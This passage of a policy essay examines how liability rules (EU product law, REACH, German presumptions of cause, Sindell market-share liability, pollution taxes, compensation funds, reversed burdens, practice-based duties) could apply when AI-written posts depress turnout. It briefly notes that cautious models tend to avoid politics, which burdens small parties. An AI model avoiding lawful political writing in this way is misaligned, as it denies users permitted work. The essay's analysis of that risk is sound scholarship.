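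But the new EU rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Like SB 53, they don't treat a lost vote as damage. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out that someone whose AI agent loses their money can't claim under the EU rules either. These rules also depend on national laws, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

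A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes the directive's definition of the duty of care, which covered fundamental rights as well as life, physical integrity and property. That definition might have given the candidate grounds for a claim, though national law would still have determined which losses counted.

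The debate has revived since AI agents began causing incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. A week later, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

### No data, no market

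Other fields have long had victims who couldn't prove who harmed them, or regulators who couldn't measure each company's share of the harm. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, deals with this before a product goes on sale by requiring companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and submit safety data. Larger quantities require more data.

Registration doesn't mean anyone has found the chemical safe. To restrict most chemicals, the authorities still have to show that the risk is unacceptable. For a shorter list of especially dangerous substances, the company has to persuade the authorities that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Under REACH, then, the company must always produce evidence, but it has to persuade the authorities only for substances on the shorter list.

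Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances since the law took effect in 2007, but the quality of the data has been a persistent problem. When German government scientists checked the files on high-volume chemicals in the 2010s, they found that about a third lacked required information, although the chemicals were already on sale.

An equivalent law for AI could bar developers from releasing a model until they had submitted tests of its safeguards and random samples showing how people used its predecessor. Unlike affirmative safety, it wouldn't require them to prove that the risk was below a threshold. It could also require more evidence from services with more users.

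Such a law would produce much better evidence about use than the developers' case reports do, but little evidence about effects. A toxicologist can learn something about a chemical's danger to everyone by testing it on cells or animals. But the effect of a gloomy post depends on who publishes it, where and when, and nobody knows any of that when a developer submits its data.

### Presuming the cause

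Under Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990, a court presumes that an industrial plant caused a neighbor's damage if the plant was capable of causing it, given what it released, the weather, and the time and place. The operator can defeat the presumption by proving that the plant complied with its operating rules and had no malfunction. The presumption also fails if something else could have caused the damage.

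These exceptions are broad, and the Act has led to few reported judgments. A plant can harm its neighbours while following every rule, and neighbours who fall ill can rarely exclude every other possible cause.

The port-city candidate's case would fail under the second exception. Nearly every chatbot can write the dockworker's post, so the presumption would initially apply to the developers of all those chatbots. But people also stay at home because of rain or boredom, and any such alternative cause would defeat the presumption. Without the exception, developers would have to pay for ordinary low turnout.

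A narrower presumption could cover only who wrote a post. In the earlier example, a positive watermark test raised the probability that ChatGPT had written a suspicious post from 50% to 94%. Based on that result, a court could presume that ChatGPT wrote the post unless OpenAI searched a complete set of stored outputs and found no match. The candidate would still have to show how the post affected voters.

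American judges have developed presumptions of their own. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages.

In another case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that some acts are negligent because they make a particular kind of accident more likely. If that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar reasoning to help people who sue AI developers, because courts are often more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

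In the sailor's case, though, everyone knew that a man was missing. The court had to connect a known failure to a known loss. The candidate can't show that even one vote was lost because of the posts, so even with proof that the developer had been careless, the court would have no loss to connect to that carelessness.

### Liability by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court dealt with victims who knew which drug had harmed them but not which company had made it. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, which her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years Sindell couldn't identify the one that had supplied her mother.

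The court let Sindell sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of that market unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

The court's rule can be fair over many cases even if it is wrong in each one. Suppose a company sold 30% of the pills and 1,000 women became ill. With perfect records, it would pay all the damages in about 300 cases. Under the rule, it pays 30% of the damages in all 1,000, which comes to the same amount if the women's losses are similar.

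The calculation works because every company's pills were equally dangerous, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. In *InfoOps Bench*, one model complied with 9% of requests for propaganda and another with 91%. Suppose the candidate wins €1 million from two developers, a careful one with 80% of the chatbot market and a careless one with 20%. The careful developer owes €800,000 even if the careless one's model wrote nearly all the propaganda, and it could reduce its share by losing customers but not by improving its safeguards.

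Courts have seldom extended the rule beyond DES. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns, partly because guns aren't interchangeable and their makers hadn't all marketed them the same way. As Ramakrishnan notes, asbestos cases have had far more practical importance than DES cases, but courts relaxed the ordinary rules on causation in other ways for asbestos.

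A court could use each developer's share of the propaganda instead of its share of the market. That would restore the reward for good safeguards, but only where someone can measure the shares. Similar writing styles often make this impossible.

### A tax on the total

Kathleen Segerson, an economist, proposed a way to manage without shares in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988). Rain washes fertiliser off many farms into one river, where a regulator can measure the total but not what each farm contributed. In a simple version of her proposal, every polluter pays for the whole excess:

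each polluter's bill = damage per unit × (total pollution − target)

Suppose three farms each release 10 units, and each unit does €90 of damage. A farm can cut its first unit for €20, its second for €40, and so on, with each further unit costing €20 more. If the farms split the bill for the damage equally, cutting one unit saves a farm only €30. If each farm has to pay the full €90, it has a reason to cut much more:

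| Unit that a farm cuts | Cost of the cut | Worth it if the farm saves €30? | Worth it if the farm saves €90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €20 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | €40 | No | Yes |
| Third | €60 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | €80 | No | Yes |
| Fifth | €100 | No | No |

The regulator therefore sets the target at 18 units, the total if each farm cuts four. If all three do so, nobody pays anything. If one farm cuts nothing, the total is 22 and every farm owes €90 for each of the four excess units, or €360. The farm that cut nothing saved €200, so it is €160 worse off than if it had made the cuts, which gives it a reason to reduce its pollution even though nobody can measure its share.

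The other two farms also owe €360 each, although they did everything right. The regulator collects €1,080 for an excess that caused €360 of damage. This unfairness may be one reason governments have rarely tried the idea.

Florida came fairly close in 1994, when it taxed farmland south of Lake Okeechobee and gave farmers credits if the phosphorus leaving the whole area fell by more than 25%. Phosphorus fell, but Florida also required farmers to change their practices, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop the credits caused.

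A regulator could tax AI developers on the total amount of AI-written propaganda that a panel of voters sees, without working out whose model wrote it. But when one developer blocks an influence operation, the operators may move to a rival's model. Fertiliser pollution doesn't have this problem, because other farms don't release more when one farm cuts its own.

In the earlier example with the three notices, ninety people lost their votes, and any one of the notices would have been enough to cause this. Suppose a tax charges each developer €1,000 for every lost vote, so each owes €90,000. If only developer A blocks its notice, ninety people still lose their votes and A still owes €90,000. If all three block theirs, nobody owes anything. The tax therefore gives developers a reason to share details of banned accounts and agree on safeguards, but no reason to act alone.

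That could be useful if every important developer were subject to the tax, but an open-weight model from a company abroad could keep the total high whatever the taxed developers did. Measurement errors would matter too. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the detector's false-alarm rate more than doubled the estimated number of posts, and it would more than double a tax bill too.

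### Paying from a common fund

A compensation fund collects money from a whole industry and pays victims without establishing which company harmed them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests two American models for AI: the vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on every dose, and the insurance pool for nuclear power.

The vaccine programme presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on its list and began within a set time, unless there is evidence of another cause. For example, the list includes severe allergic reactions that begin within four hours of certain vaccinations. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine was responsible.

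Kierans and colleagues explain that the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability, which a 1957 law limits to the maximum insurance available to the industry. The arrangement is meant to pay victims quickly, but an accident could cause more damage than the cap covers.

Both schemes can at least identify people who are ill or have lost their homes, but an election fund would have trouble deciding whom to pay. Any candidate who lost narrowly could claim the cost of the campaign. A person who saw a false closing time for the polls and arrived too late has a better claim, but money can't restore a vote after the result is final.

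The fund might do more good by paying for prevention and measurement, since nobody would have to prove who had caused what. It could finance the voter panel, help election offices correct false notices, and pay for large studies of how propaganda affects turnout.

A flat levy also gives developers little incentive to prevent misuse. If developers pay €1 for every million words their models write, a developer that halves the misuse of its model pays as much as before. Insurers solve this problem by charging safer customers less. The fund could do the same by planting fake operations on each service and lowering the levy for developers that catch more of them.

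### The case for reversing the burden

Supporters of reversing the burden of proof first argue that the developer has better access to information, since it can search its own records and the candidate can't. But that advantage mostly doesn't extend to what happens outside the developer's own service.

The incentive to look for evidence is a stronger reason. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that tests its product for dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it. The tests may help prove causation, and they may show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. As long as missing evidence helps the defendant, a purely self-interested developer has reason not to look for it.

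Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation can also reward developers for releasing open-weight models, even though these are riskier, because there may be no logs to tie an attack to the model. If missing evidence counted against developers, the lack of logs would no longer protect them.

Developers also earn money from their models, including from customers who misuse them. If the public bears the cost of that misuse, the price of the service is too low and the developer has too little reason to prevent the misuse. The argument is weaker for a developer that gives its model away, though it may profit in other ways.

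Finally, developers can prevent some of the harm. Long before the case above, Calabresi argued as a scholar that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The developer may well be in that position for a forged recording of a candidate, because it can block such requests. For the dockworker's post, it may be the social media company, which can see that eighty accounts are working together.

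### What a reversed burden could do

If nobody can supply the required proof, demanding it before release amounts to a ban, and legislators who want to ban chatbots should do so openly. In the earlier example, even a study of everyone the operation reached would probably have been too small to rule out a loss of 250 votes. A regulator that required that precision would keep every chatbot off the market, including harmless ones.

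If the burden applied only after a model's release, developers could sell chatbots but would lose nearly every lawsuit, however careful they had been. Ramakrishnan gives an example of how this can create a bad incentive. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it. If it has to pay regardless of how careful it was, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, but it does have one if reasonable care can protect it in court.

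Users' privacy would suffer too. A developer that loses its case whenever records are missing has reason to keep every conversation, check every customer's identity and store these records for years. Legislators could reduce this pressure by accepting random samples and planted test cases as evidence, and by not holding deletions against a developer if they followed a published schedule. The developer would then have less evidence about any particular post, but sensitive conversations, such as users' medical questions, would be less likely to be exposed.

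Large companies could afford the burden more easily. A €20 million study would take 0.1% of a year's revenue at a company that earns €20 billion, but 50% at one that earns €40 million. SB 53 limits its heaviest duties to large developers, which helps small ones but also lets operators move to developers with fewer duties. REACH handles part of this problem better by making companies that register the same chemical submit most of their data together. AI developers could likewise share the cost of a voter panel, since one panel would produce evidence about all of them.

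The effect on lawful political speech is harder to fix. A developer that might have to prove a post was harmless can protect itself by making its model avoid politics, as some of the safer models in *InfoOps Bench* tended to do. A small party without paid writers would lose more from this than a large one, and far more than a government that can run its own model.

The US Supreme Court recognised this danger in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California required veterans who wanted a tax exemption to show that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government. The court struck this down because people who must prove that their speech is lawful will avoid saying lawful things that might be hard to defend. It is uncertain how far this reasoning protects AI developers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which the judge was not prepared,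 at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

Developers can also object that they only make a tool and that the operator chose to deceive voters. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how responsibility spreads out when several companies supply parts of an AI system. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because the same model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code. It recommends regulating particular uses and everyone involved in them. For elections, that would include the operator and the social media company.

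This objection shows only that developers shouldn't carry the whole burden. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, US courts tend to excuse a company for other people's misuse only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. AI developers publish reports on influence operations, so they can hardly claim that they couldn't have foreseen them. But using those reports against developers in court would give them a reason to stop publishing.

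Nuclear law takes a middle position, Kierans and colleagues explain, by holding a plant's operator liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator's own security was inadequate. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reaches a similar view by comparing a developer to a dice maker, who doesn't choose which number comes up but does choose how many sides each die has and how they are weighted. Similarly, the developer chose how easily one customer could order two thousand posts like the dockworker's, even though it didn't choose to publish them.

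### Practices instead of results

A developer that can't prove how little harm its model did can still prove what steps it took to prevent misuse. The German law allows plant operators to defend themselves this way, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

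For elections, a developer might promise to check 100,000 random conversations a month, catch at least 20% of planted influence operations, and fix any published way around its safeguards within 24 hours during a campaign. An auditor could test all of this without knowing how anyone voted. The developer would not have to archive conversations permanently or prove what any voter was thinking. A small developer could make promises that cost less to keep, provided the law set a minimum.

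Without a required minimum, developers would have reason to promise very little. A developer that promised to check a hundred conversations a year would only have to check that many to keep its word. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, because each developer proposes its own risk tiers for manipulation.

However, courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo and decided a careful owner would have bought one. A court could similarly decide that a developer should have planted test cases, which cost little, even if none of its competitors did.

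Under such a rule, the candidate in the port city would first ask whether the developer had kept its promises and whether those promises were good enough. If the developer had missed a published loophole for three weeks before the vote, the court could require it to show that operators hadn't used the loophole. The developer's logs can help to show this, because the loophole was in its own service. The candidate would still have to show that the posts lost them votes, but a regulator could fine the developer for the broken promise without that proof.

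A candidate who sued a developer over AI-written posts would lose the case if the developer had kept its promises and those promises were reasonable, even if the posts had decided the election. Rules about developers' practices therefore leave the risk of such harm with candidates and voters. Making developers pay for all such harm would in theory relieve candidates and voters of that risk, but only if someone could tell which harms the developers' models had caused.
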